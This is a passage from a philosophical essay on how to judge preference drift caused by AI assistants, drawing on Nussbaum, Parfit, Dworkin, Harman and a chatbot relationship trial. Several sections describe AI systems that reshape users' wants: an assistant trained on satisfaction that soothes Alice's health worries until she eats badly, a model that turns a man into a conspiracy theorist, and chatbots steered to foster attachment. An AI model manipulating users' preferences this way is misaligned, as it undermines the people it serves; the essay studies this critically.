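The disagreement matters more in practice for the essayist. We assumed that she wouldn't return to long essays and evenings with friends even if both were freely available, which makes her more like the hostages than like Jayamma. If she would still refuse with full information, Baber's account implies that her new life is better for her, because she prefers it. Judged by a list of capabilities, she could still have lost something.

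### Who writes the list

An obvious objection to Nussbaum's list of capabilities is that whoever writes it is unlikely to live in the deprivation it is meant to address. Her main reply is that the list gives people options they may decline. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Her *Adaptive preferences and women's options* concedes that the list relies on an ideal of critical reasoning that many people don't live by. A woman who thinks a good life means following tradition without question can decline to use her capability for critical reflection, but she may still object that the list treats her outlook as something she needs a way out of.

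Sen avoids part of the problem by leaving each society to choose and weigh capabilities through public discussion, rather than fixing a list himself. But the people in that discussion may have the same resigned attitudes that led him to distrust contentment. Baber also finds Nussbaum's list too vague to settle practical disputes. For example, it includes a life of normal length, but 85 years is normal in a rich country today and was exceptional for most of history. It also includes living with concern for animals, which is easier for a hiker than for a farmer who loses livestock to predators.

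In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader keeps an objective standard but denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. Suppose a woman eats last and least because she needs her husband's goodwill to keep their daughter in school. She may understand her situation and have chosen well. If we call her choice non-autonomous, we give outsiders an excuse to ignore her and overlook the bad options that explain her choice. For Khader, a preference is suspect when it conflicts with basic flourishing, was formed under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions and after discussion.

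Khader's account gives outsiders a reason to talk to the woman and improve her options, but not to decide for her. It also includes a prediction that could be false. If the household has plenty of food, the daughter's schooling is secure, and the woman still prefers to eat too little after talking it over, the suspicion was at least partly mistaken. This gives her later self a large say, but only after her circumstances have improved, as judged by the objective standard.

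### Disabled people's testimony

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they wouldn't choose to be otherwise. Philosophers have often explained this away as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objected in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that this explanation assumes what it should prove, because we look for adaptation only when we have already decided that a condition is bad. Nobody dismisses a sighted person's contentment as adaptation to sight, although sighted people have also grown used to their bodies. If calling contentment adaptation were enough to dismiss it, a majority could dismiss the testimony of any minority whose way of life it disliked.

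Some of this testimony is also better evidence than the fox's remark about the grapes. The fox had never tasted the grapes, but a woman who became deaf at thirty has lived both with and without hearing and can compare them. Her view may still have adapted to her deafness, but those who contradict her have usually experienced only one of the two.

Defenders of the capability approach can reply by describing capabilities more generally. They can say that the ability to communicate is what matters, and a deaf person can communicate among people who sign. If she can't follow a court hearing, the court can provide an interpreter. This reply works well for communication, but it is less clear how to describe bodily health generally enough to avoid judging disability. Barnes's warning therefore still applies, and whoever draws up the list should treat disabled people's testimony as evidence about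 what belongs on it.

The warning also affects how we judge dependence on AI. Suppose a man with severe dyslexia writes all his letters with an AI assistant. He has never been able to write them unaided, and he now corresponds with people he used to avoid. If we counted every dependence as a loss, we would have to object to his assistant and to reading glasses. It is better to ask what he can do with help that he controls and can count on. If the company could withdraw the assistant next month, or if the assistant changed his letters in ways he couldn't detect, his new capability would be less secure than it looks.

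### What a person can still do after drift

The economics of AI has begun to draw on this tradition. The first theorem of welfare economics states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem takes preferences as given, so it doesn't cover an AI system that changes what people want. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, revises it by writing a person's welfare as *W(x, r, s)*, where *x* is what she consumes, *r* is her rights to choose for herself, and *s* is the institutions that govern things like manipulation and delegation to AI. Two people can consume the same things and have different welfare if only one of them chose freely. Perrier holds that satisfying a preference induced in a person is not equivalent in welfare to satisfying one she formed herself.

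In the example from the first section, an assistant that steered the essayist towards short pieces satisfied her new wants to degree 9, while one that left her wants alone satisfied them to degree 6. On Perrier's view, we can't conclude that steering was better for her, because the 9 measures how well the assistant satisfied a want it had produced. But the model doesn't specify how much to discount the 9, and Elster's difficulties show how hard it is to say which preferences are self-formed. The revised theorem also compares outcomes only under the same institutions, so it doesn't rank a world with more manipulation against one with less.

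A companion paper, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), covers cases in which one agent alters the process that generates another's preferences. To compare the second agent's welfare when her preferences vary with context, the model needs a "welfare selector", a rule that fixes which preferences count. Choosing that rule amounts to choosing which self should judge, and a standard based on capabilities is attractive because it can postpone that choice. Ruan proposes such a standard in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). Ruan warns that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create, and would measure the systems' value by what they add to people's lasting capabilities. Under this proposal, gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss below critical thresholds.

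For drift, this means asking what the person can still do before asking what she wants. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's own developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances in which she can use them. A man who has relied on his phone for directions for years may have lost the internal capability to find his way around a city. Someone who has moved most of his conversation to a chatbot may be as good company as ever but lack the combined capability, because he has nobody left to call. Practice might help the first man, but the second needs other people to make time for him again.

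A person has the capability to change course if she can notice where her habits are leading, consider an alternative and act on it. Her earlier and later selves both have reason to want this capability, even if they disagree about which life is better. It keeps the earlier self's way of life within reach, and the later self's tastes may change again. People who take vows or have children close options on purpose and often live better for it, so losing an option is not always a harm. The loss is more troubling when nobody decided on it, as when preferences drift.

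The essayist could test whether she has lost an ability or only changed her taste by putting the assistant aside for a month and attempting a 5,000-word essay on a question she can't yet answer. If the work is slow but manageable, she has kept the ability. If she can't hold the argument together after the third page, she has lost an internal capability. Her sincere contentment wouldn't have revealed the loss, and she may not have known about it herself, because someone who never attempts long essays gets no evidence that she can't write them.

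She should also send a draft to her friends, who may no longer have time for it. The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that some of her old company could come back quickly. If it doesn't, she has lost a combined capability even though she argues as well as ever. In both cases, the remedy is to restore the option, perhaps through occasional unaided work or an assistant that suggests showing a draft to a friend. The approach doesn't require her to write long essays again.

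If a person still passes every check after her preferences change, the capabilities approach gives no grounds for objecting. That seems right for small changes. A man who once loved choral music and now prefers crime novels has probably lost nothing if he can still follow a fugue and get to a concert. But suppose a woman used to give a tenth of her income to famine relief, and two years of conversations with an AI assistant led her to stop because she now thinks charity is mostly vanity. She has the same money, friends and powers of reasoning as before, and she could resume her donations tomorrow. Her earlier self would be appalled, and we can't judge from a list of capabilities whether that reaction would be right.

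The standard can also fail to identify a loss for the essayist if we describe her abilities broadly. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use one's imagination and thought, and someone who publishes polished essays every month is far above any reasonable threshold for that. We find a loss only if we describe the capability more narrowly, as being able to follow a question to an answer she hadn't planned. That ability stands out because her earlier self cared about it. Neither Sen nor Nussbaum gives a reason to single it out over other abilities, such as being able to finish a piece in an afternoon, which she has gained.

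## Judging drift by the person's earlier values

A list of capabilities can't fault the woman who stopped giving to famine relief, but her earlier self would object at once. We can turn that reaction into an argument:

1. The earlier self formed her values before the influence began, so the influence can't have biased them.
2. The later self judges by values that the influence helped to produce, so her approval can't settle whether it was good for her.
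3. A change in what someone wants should be answerable to the person it happened to, meaning the person as she was when it began.
4. Drift therefore harms a person when her earlier self would reject it.

The argument is plausible only if the earlier self knows the facts. If the donor stopped giving because the charity was wasting her money, her earlier self would accept the change once she heard the reason. But her earlier self would still be appalled if the donor had stopped only because she had come to see charity as vanity.

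This standard is practical in that nobody has to define a good life or guess what the person would think after ideal reflection. The earlier self really existed and could have left instructions.

### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to shipwreck. He tells his crew to block their own ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Almost everyone thinks the crew should follow the earlier order. Ulysses foresaw the temptation, the song takes away his judgment, and he will be glad of the ropes once the ship has passed. Drift usually lacks these features, since people rarely foresee it, can still think while it happens, and may never regret it.

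Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a case somewhere between the two in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Two philosophers who discussed similar requests would probably advise the assistant differently. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers a friend who promises never to give someone cigarettes, even if he begs for them. Begging doesn't release the friend from the promise, because addiction clouds judgment. But Parfit reports that most of us believe a person whose judgment isn't clouded can always waive a promise made to him. Orders work the same way. If a general tells his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, and then tells them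 to retreat, they should retreat. On this view, the assistant may refuse Alice if she is in the grip of a craving, but not if she has calmly changed her mind.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, gives the later request more weight if the person is competent when he makes it. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one in a moment of weakness. After an accident, he needs blood to survive and pleads for it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow, because a competent person's plea is a fresh exercise of his autonomy. But if the accident had deranged him, his plea wouldn't cancel the document, and giving him blood would violate his autonomy. Alice isn't deranged, so by this reasoning the assistant should order the food, however strong her craving.

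The disagreement matters less for Alice than for the Jehovah's Witness, because her decision about fast food can wait. The assistant could remind her of what she asked for and offer to cancel the rule in the morning. If she then rereads her reasons for the rule and still cancels it, neither philosopher would let her earlier self overrule her.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version in which the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied, though "initial Alice" would find the outcome horrifying. Alice's waiver of her original instruction is suspect because the assistant she gave it to wore down her reasons for it. The earlier Alice has a legitimate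 complaint, but it is mostly about how the assistant treated her instruction, and it would stand even if her fears about food had been exaggerated.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

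Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly regard her promise as still binding. If her husband can still think clearly, she can't treat him like the smoker, so her only ground is that she made the promise to someone else. In Parfit's view, a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we can describe one life as a series of selves. On that description, the wife made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man who succeeded him can't release her from it.

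In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that this reasoning also undermines the original document. Parfit holds that a person can bind only himself by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man was signing away someone else's inheritance. The wife has also aged twenty years, so she may be a new self whom the promise no longer binds. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to cancel it. Beck adds that marriage vows end at death, so a wife who thought her husband had ceased to exist would be his widow.

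Beck's objection creates a dilemma for anyone who wants the earlier self to have the final say. If the earlier and later selves are the same person, the later self can change her mind, as anyone can. If they are different people, the earlier self has no more right to dictate the later one's tastes than to dictate a stranger's. The earlier self could still complain that the drift had ended her existence, but this is hard to believe after eighteen months with a writing assistant, because the essayist remembers her old evenings well and has the same character and most of the same plans.

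Sympathy for the young nobleman may also have little to do with his being earlier. Another young landowner might despise the peasants, fear that he will soften with age, and make his wife promise never to let him give them land. If he wants to give it to them at fifty, few people would think she betrays anyone by agreeing. The two cases have the same structure, so our different reactions must come from what we think of the two men's ideals. In the first version of the story, in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the young man describes his possible successor "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, the young man calls him a "corrupted later self", but we can't tell whether the change was a corruption just from knowing which values came first.

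### Margo's directive

An advance directive is a patient's instructions for a time when she can't make decisions about her own care. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells a case that Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia and is happy. She eats heartily and spends hours gazing at the same magazines. Years earlier, she made clear that she did not want her life extended in any way if she reached this state. If she catches a pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should her doctors withhold them?

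Dworkin argues that we respect people's choices so that each person can shape a life according to her own values. He considers another explanation, that people usually know their own interests best, but we also let people make choices they admit are bad for them, such as smoking. That explanation would also give Margo's directive little force, because she wrote it about circumstances she had never experienced. On Dworkin's view, deciding how one's life should end is part of shaping it, so the decision stands when the person can no longer make such decisions. He calls this precedent autonomy. He accepts that it could mean refusing treatment to a patient who pleads for it, though he allows that others might have humane reasons to give it anyway. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he considered ignoring Margo's directive the greater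 cruelty.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their well-being. Patients with dementia often adapt to lives they once thought unbearable, and many have forgotten the values behind their directives. Dresser would keep directives but limit their power over patients whose current well-being is under no clear threat.

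Dworkin could answer that Margo's happiness shows she was wrong only if she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. She may instead have thought that a life like this would be a bad ending to hers, however pleasant it felt. It is also hard to appeal to experience, because neither self can compare the two lives. The earlier Margo had never lived with dementia, and the later one can't recall what she valued before.

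The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an intermediate position from Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Jaworska distinguishes the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to run her own life and still care deeply about her family. Jaworska holds that the capacity to value is enough to give the patient's present interests authority over her earlier ones, and that her caregivers should help her act on those present interests. Margo's case would then depend on whether she still values things or only enjoys them.

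Their disagreement largely disappears when drift leaves a person fully competent. Dworkin lets a past decision bind someone only if he didn't change his mind while he was still in charge of his own life, and the essayist was fully in charge of hers when she changed her mind. He also requires an actual decision that anticipated the circumstances, not just a choice that would fit the person's former habits better. So although Dworkin gives the earlier self the most power of the three, he would give the essayist's earlier self no power over her now. Dresser and Jaworska would look to her present concerns anyway.

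He does suggest that a patient with dementia may lack autonomy if his choices are "radically discontinuous" with his former values. If we applied that to competent people, a sincere religious convert would lose the right to decide for himself on converting. The suggestion makes sense only if we treat the discontinuity as a sign of lost capacity in someone we already have reason to think is ill.

The arguments so far concern who has the right to decide, which is a separate question from whether the person has changed for the worse. The earlier self might have no authority over the later one and still be right that the drift was harmful.

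### How good a judge the earlier self is

Values that the assistant hasn't influenced may still be unsound. The donor may have given a tenth of her income because her parents did, and never asked herself why.

It can also be unclear which earlier self to ask. Suppose the essayist used to write 5,000 words at a time, and each month she would happily accept pieces 9% shorter than the month before. After eighteen months, she is writing about 900 words. At each step she approves of the next cut, and only her much earlier selves would reject the result. The argument chooses the self from before the influence began, but someone who has used AI systems since childhood has no adult self from before then.

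Even when we know which self to ask, her wishes may no longer apply. Parfit notes that some desires depend on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, and wanting the city saved even if he should stop caring about it. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If past desires counted equally, he might have to keep paying into the Venice fund for the rest of his life because his old desire was so strong and lasted so long, even though he has no present or future wish to do so. Most people would find that hard to believe. Parfit thinks that someone who drops a desire because he no longer accepts the ideal behind it can rationally ignore that desire, except in the minority of cases where he regards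 the change as a corruption.

The earlier self may also fail to foresee how she will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 and asked them how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They were also willing to overpay for future opportunities to enjoy what they currently liked.

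Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves and had no data on actual change, since it didn't follow anyone for ten years. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their predictions of future change could still be accurate.

The writer David Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can expect to change without expecting any particular change. Suppose a person has a favourite food, band, hobby, friend and holiday, and each independently has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, yet there is about an 83% chance that at least one will change. Berreby notes that only the study's questions about personality avoid this problem, by comparing like with like. According to SciTechDaily, other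 psychologists think people may simply be reluctant to predict what they can't know.

The evidence for an illusion is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. But an earlier self who is too uncertain to make a prediction has thought no more about her future life than one who wrongly expects to stay the same. In either case, she is unlikely to have left instructions about that life, and her first reaction to it may be little more than surprise. If the illusion is real, the later self is no better placed to judge, because she will also think she has finished changing.

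A more basic problem is that the argument would rule out moral learning. Suppose a man who hits his children, as his father hit him, gradually comes to think this is cruel. His earlier self, knowing all the same facts, would call this change weakness. The argument implies that the man has been harmed, and it would imply the same if he had changed his mind by talking to an AI system. Always deferring to earlier selves would lock people into their earlier values. Carroll and colleagues also find this lock-in in formal models of AI systems that serve a person's initial preferences. A defender could make an exception for changes made for good reasons, but then the quality of the reasons, rather than the earlier self's rejection, would separate harm from growth.

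### Using the earlier self's objection

The argument fails as a definition of harm, but the earlier self's rejection is still evidence. Most small changes in people would not have bothered their earlier selves, so when one would have appalled them, we have a reason to find out how it happened. The donor's earlier self can't establish that giving up charity was a mistake, but her reaction is a reason to ask what persuaded her and whether the assistant ever gave her the case for giving. Later approval alone would never prompt those questions, because the donor is at peace with her decision.

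The essayist left no instruction, so we have to reconstruct her objection from what she valued. She would probably have predicted that she would be lonely without the evenings of argument, but she now says she is content. Her wish for those evenings may also have been like the wish to swim by moonlight, which gives her no reason to act once it has gone. She might have cared about discovering things in her essays more as Parfit's narrator cares about Venice, and so have wanted to keep discovering them even if she later lost interest.

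She could check that part of her objection by rereading her last twenty pieces and counting how many ended somewhere she hadn't planned. If none did, she might reply that it no longer matters, because she now finds the old essays slack. She may be right, but she can't settle it by her taste alone. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*, so a writer's judgment can decline along with her work. She could give some old and new pieces to readers who don't know which are which. If they find the old ones slack too, her earlier self was probably just attached to a habit. If they find something missing from the new ones, she has a reason to reconsider, though she may still decide to write as she does now.

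An assistant could make such checks easier by asking new users what they would be sorry to lose and showing them their answers six months later. The answers wouldn't bind anyone, so this would avoid most of the trouble with Alice's instruction. The essayist might laugh at her old answers, but she would at least have compared what she used to want with what she wants now, which she never did while her preferences were drifting.

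## Judging drift by the person's later values

If the essayist laughs at her old answers, she is judging them as her later self, and there is a good case for letting that self judge. She remembers spending slow evenings on long drafts and also knows what it is like to finish a piece in an afternoon, while her earlier self knew only the slower way of working. Similarly, we would normally trust someone who has lived in both Leeds and Lisbon to compare the two cities over someone who has never left Leeds.

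She also has a strong reason to judge carefully, because she will bear the result. If short pieces are a mistake, she will spend the next ten years on them. And anyone who overrules a competent adult about her own life owes her a justification. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes a similar rule for regulators, who should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. Evidence can rebut the presumption, but whoever wants to overrule the choice has to produce it.

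These are strong reasons to let her decide what to do now, but weaker reasons to believe that the drift was good for her. If a religious order recruited a man in the month after his wife died, nobody may drag him out, but we can still doubt that the recruitment did him good. The essayist's experience of both lives is also less balanced than it looks, because she remembers the old one with her present tastes. A woman who no longer likes sweet wine can remember drinking it at twenty-five, but she can't taste it as she did then.

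### Influences that produce their own approval

If an influence leads someone to value something, and valuing it leads her to approve of the influence, she will approve whenever the influence succeeds, whether or not the thing deserves to be valued. A music teacher who gives a pupil a love of Bach may be thanked for it years later, and so may a recruiter who gives a lonely student a love of his sect. Successful education and successful manipulation both lead to later approval, so the thanks show that each influence worked but not whether it did any good.

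Carroll and colleagues notice the same thing in a toy model in which an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants to see conspiracy theories. If we keep the mathematics and change only the story, the influence can look desirable.

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses an extreme case from the journalist A. J. Liebling, in which an old clown from the Fratellini family fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown's gratitude doesn't improve our opinion of his father. Howard also recalls John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. The patient later sincerely endorses both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thinks this does nothing to justify the psychiatrist. If asked why the patient would be glad, the psychiatrist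 could only say that he had treated her.

Howard thinks Rawls reaches this conclusion too quickly. All our values have causes, and parents and schools shape children's values without asking them. If the patient can now defend her belief with reasons that don't depend on the treatment, her approval may count for something. That seems right, but then her reasons matter more than her approval, and we could assess them without knowing whether she was grateful.

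Later approval may still be weak evidence that an influence was good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of people later approve of influences that were good for them, 95% approve of influences that harmed them, and the rest regret them. If good and harmful influences are equally likely, a person's approval raises the chance that the influence was good from 50% to about 51%. Her regret would raise the chance that it was harmful to about 71%, because regret is more common after harmful influences. On these numbers, we would learn more from one user who regrets a chatbot's advice than from one who rates it highly, and a developer who trained a system on later approval would reward harmful influences almost as often as good ones.

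### Harman on being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by predicting whether they will later approve of them. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she must choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She expects that if she works, she will be glad the next day that she did, so she concludes that she should work. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy.

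A fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child could reason in the same way. She can predict that she will be glad she had the child, because she will love it. Yet almost everyone thinks she should wait. Harman argues that at thirty, the mother might reasonably prefer the life with her child, even while accepting that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Harman therefore rejects the explanation that she should wait because her later preference would be a mistake, caused by love distorting her judgment.

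The mistake is in moving from the later preference to the earlier one. Harman's principle behind this step is roughly that if a person reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer something later, and that she will be in no worse position to judge it then, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change between now and then. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, since it depends partly on whom we love and what kind of person we have become. The fourteen-year-old doesn't yet love the child, so she doesn't have the mother's reason for being glad.

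Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. She will be glad she worked on the paper because doing so really is the better choice, so her expected gladness is good evidence for it. It isn't good evidence if she knows the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading information. Nor is it good evidence if it would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

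Harman's example of the Army Reserves is the closest to preference drift. Someone who likes his habit of challenging authority, and doesn't mind being called lazy, is thinking of joining in peacetime. He predicts that the Reserves would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and that he would then value these traits. Harman thinks his future approval is a bad reason to join, although she admits that the mistake is less obvious than in the other cases. He may still have good reasons to become tougher.

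An obvious reply is that the fourteen-year-old would be glad either way. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad she waited, so the same reasoning supports both choices. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find a similar problem with judging laws by whether they make people better off by their own standards. For some life-changing decisions, people might be happy with either choice, so the test gives no unique answer.

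When a person would later be glad of either choice, the strength of her gladness is a poor guide to what she should do. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child and could not bear the thought of the child not existing. If she stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad she had been prudent. Her gladness would differ this much because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

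The philosopher Caspar Hare suggested a simpler diagnosis to Harman: a later preference can't justify a choice if the person will have that preference only if she makes the choice. Harman's choice to work on her paper passes this test, because she will wish she had worked even if she goes to the film. The teenager's choice fails because she will prefer it later only if she makes it. Harman replies that the test would miss some bad arguments if there are reasonable aversions, which are cases where someone ought to do something, would be better off for it, and would still reasonably wish she hadn't. Her reply is inconclusive because she leaves open whether any such cases exist.

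We can use Hare's test to ask whether the essayist would prefer her present life if the drift had never happened. Her earlier self probably wouldn't, so the preference seems to depend on the influence we are trying to judge. The later self's preference therefore can't settle the matter on its own. But the earlier self wasn't necessarily right, because a man who has learned to stop hitting his children would fail the same test.

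Howard goes further and denies that expecting to be glad is, on its own, even a weak reason. Someone choosing between working on her paper and seeing an old friend might be glad of either choice, although neither would change who she is. Howard would therefore consider how the person would feel in each relevant future, which still gives predicted approval some weight. Shemmer also gives it some weight in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holding that our future reasons sometimes, but not always, have authority in present deliberation.

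Harman's cases are mostly about choosing in advance, but they also help us judge a change afterwards. Elster discounted the fox's contentment because of a fault in how it arose. The mother's preference has no such fault, yet it still doesn't show that having a child at fourteen was good for her. Similarly, the essayist may reasonably prefer the life she has now, without deceiving herself, even if she would have been better off without the drift.

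### What a later self may be reporting

Someone who says she is glad of a change may mean that she likes the result, that she wouldn't go back, or that she approves of how it happened. One of these can be true without the others. A refugee who has lived in Toronto for twenty years may refuse to return home because his children are Canadian, although he has never much liked Toronto and will always resent the war that sent him there. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may welcome the money and still think the gamble was wrong.

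Only approval of how the change happened is directly about the process. The refugee's wish to stay reflects his present ties, and the child's pleasure is about the money. Even approval of the process is limited evidence, because a person can't approve of a process she doesn't know about, and a sect can teach its members to praise its recruiting methods. But someone who approves of a process can at least describe it and give reasons that other people can check.

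Interviews about attachment to AI systems can easily miss this distinction. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from an online community for people with AI partners, and included a survey of 43 people with AI companions and interviews with 13. When a company's update changed how a companion behaved, some people wrote new instructions to restore its old manner or moved it to another company's system. They clearly didn't want to lose the relationship, but that doesn't tell us whether they approved of how they became attached. The researchers also recruited mainly from groups devoted to AI companionship, where people who had regretted and ended such relationships may be hard to find.

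We can partly separate approval of a process from attachment to its result by asking what the person would choose for someone else. The woman who had a child at fourteen can be glad of her daughter and still advise that daughter to wait. Harman similarly says that we can value people as they are while choosing a different course for others. But attachment can also affect advice. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. So it is better to ask a parent whether a particular stranger should have a child now than whether she is glad she had hers.

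### Patients and the public

Health economists have had to choose between earlier and later selves in practice. To compare treatments, they rate conditions on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If someone thinks ten years with an illness are worth four years in full health, she rates the illness at 0.4. In a well-known 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, members of the public rated kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The public is like an earlier self who can only imagine living with the condition, and the patients are like the later self.

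One explanation is that patients adapt. They learn to manage the treatment and find things they can still enjoy, or they come to expect less. The other is that the public predicts badly, because people picture the needles and the machine and forget that much of a patient's week involves neither. Jason Riis and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in 2005, when they asked dialysis patients and healthy people to record their moods repeatedly during ordinary days. They found no clear evidence that the patients were less happy, which the healthy people had failed to predict.

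Dialysis patients can be in a good mood and like much of their present life, yet still want their old health back. At a rating of 0.56, they would on average give up more than four of their next ten years to be well. We would miss this if we asked only about their moods.

Having lived both ways doesn't settle the disagreement either. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues reported that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, rated life with one lower than current patients did, though both groups had lived with and without one. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have been making the best of it, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

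Official bodies have mostly preferred the general public's values to patients' values. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, asks patients to describe their own health on a questionnaire. It scores those descriptions using values from a sample of the general public. Sweden's agency for subsidizing medicines has preferred values from people who have the condition.

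Neither the patients' rating nor the public's always favours patients, because a higher rating of life with an illness raises the value of keeping patients alive but lowers the value of curing them. If patients rate life on dialysis at 0.56 and the public rates it at 0.39, keeping a patient alive on dialysis for ten years is worth 5.6 years of full health using the patients' rating and 3.9 using the public's. But a cure that replaced those ten years on dialysis with ten years of full health would add only 4.4 years using the patients' rating, compared with 6.1 using the public's.

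Under the English arrangement, patients report what their lives are like, and other people decide how much each limitation matters. The later self usually does both jobs. Splitting them would be hard to defend in the essayist's case, since she isn't asking anyone for public money. But the arrangement shows that we can treat the later self as the best source on what her present life is like without making her the only judge of its value.

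### A month with relationship-seeking chatbots

The trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* measured liking and wanting separately. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults enrolled to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal, and they left one version unaltered. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, and to either personal topics or debates about UK policy. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

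To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each conversation how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. To measure wanting, the researchers asked each week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used those versions also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The single conversation had no such effect a month later.

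Liking and wanting therefore diverged to some extent, though people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the end, by a smaller margin. Novelty also wears off in good friendships while attachment grows. The researchers consider this explanation but point out that people's sense of being understood by the chatbot also declined, which we wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship. They found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health.

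The researchers also estimated trends for each person and found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure means little alone, because they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down. If the two trends were unrelated and each was equally likely to go either way, about 25% would be expected in that group. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. The difference was about one in 11 between people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The effect seems real, though most people didn't show the pattern.

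The trial's main measures did not cover whether people approved of how the chatbot had changed what they wanted. More than nine in ten said they had enjoyed taking part in the study, but enjoying it is different from approving of that change. Someone who finished the month sad to lose the chatbot might have been pleased to discover a new source of company, or annoyed to miss something she no longer much enjoyed. A useful follow-up would be to show people their own ratings from week one and week four and ask what they thought of the change.

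### What the essayist's approval can tell us

When the essayist says she is content, she means she likes the result. We have also assumed that she wouldn't return to her old habits. She hasn't said whether she approves of how her preferences changed, and nobody seems to have asked her.

Suppose a former student asks the essayist whether to use the same assistant with the same settings. The essayist now knows that it nearly always suggests cuts. She might say, "Yes, it will teach you to finish things," which would suggest that she approves of at least part of what happened to her. Or she might say, "Use it, but keep showing your drafts to people." In that case she likes her short pieces but objects to how she stopped seeing her friends. Her advice comes from her present tastes, which favour the assistant, so an objection would be more informative than a recommendation, and we should take it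 seriously.

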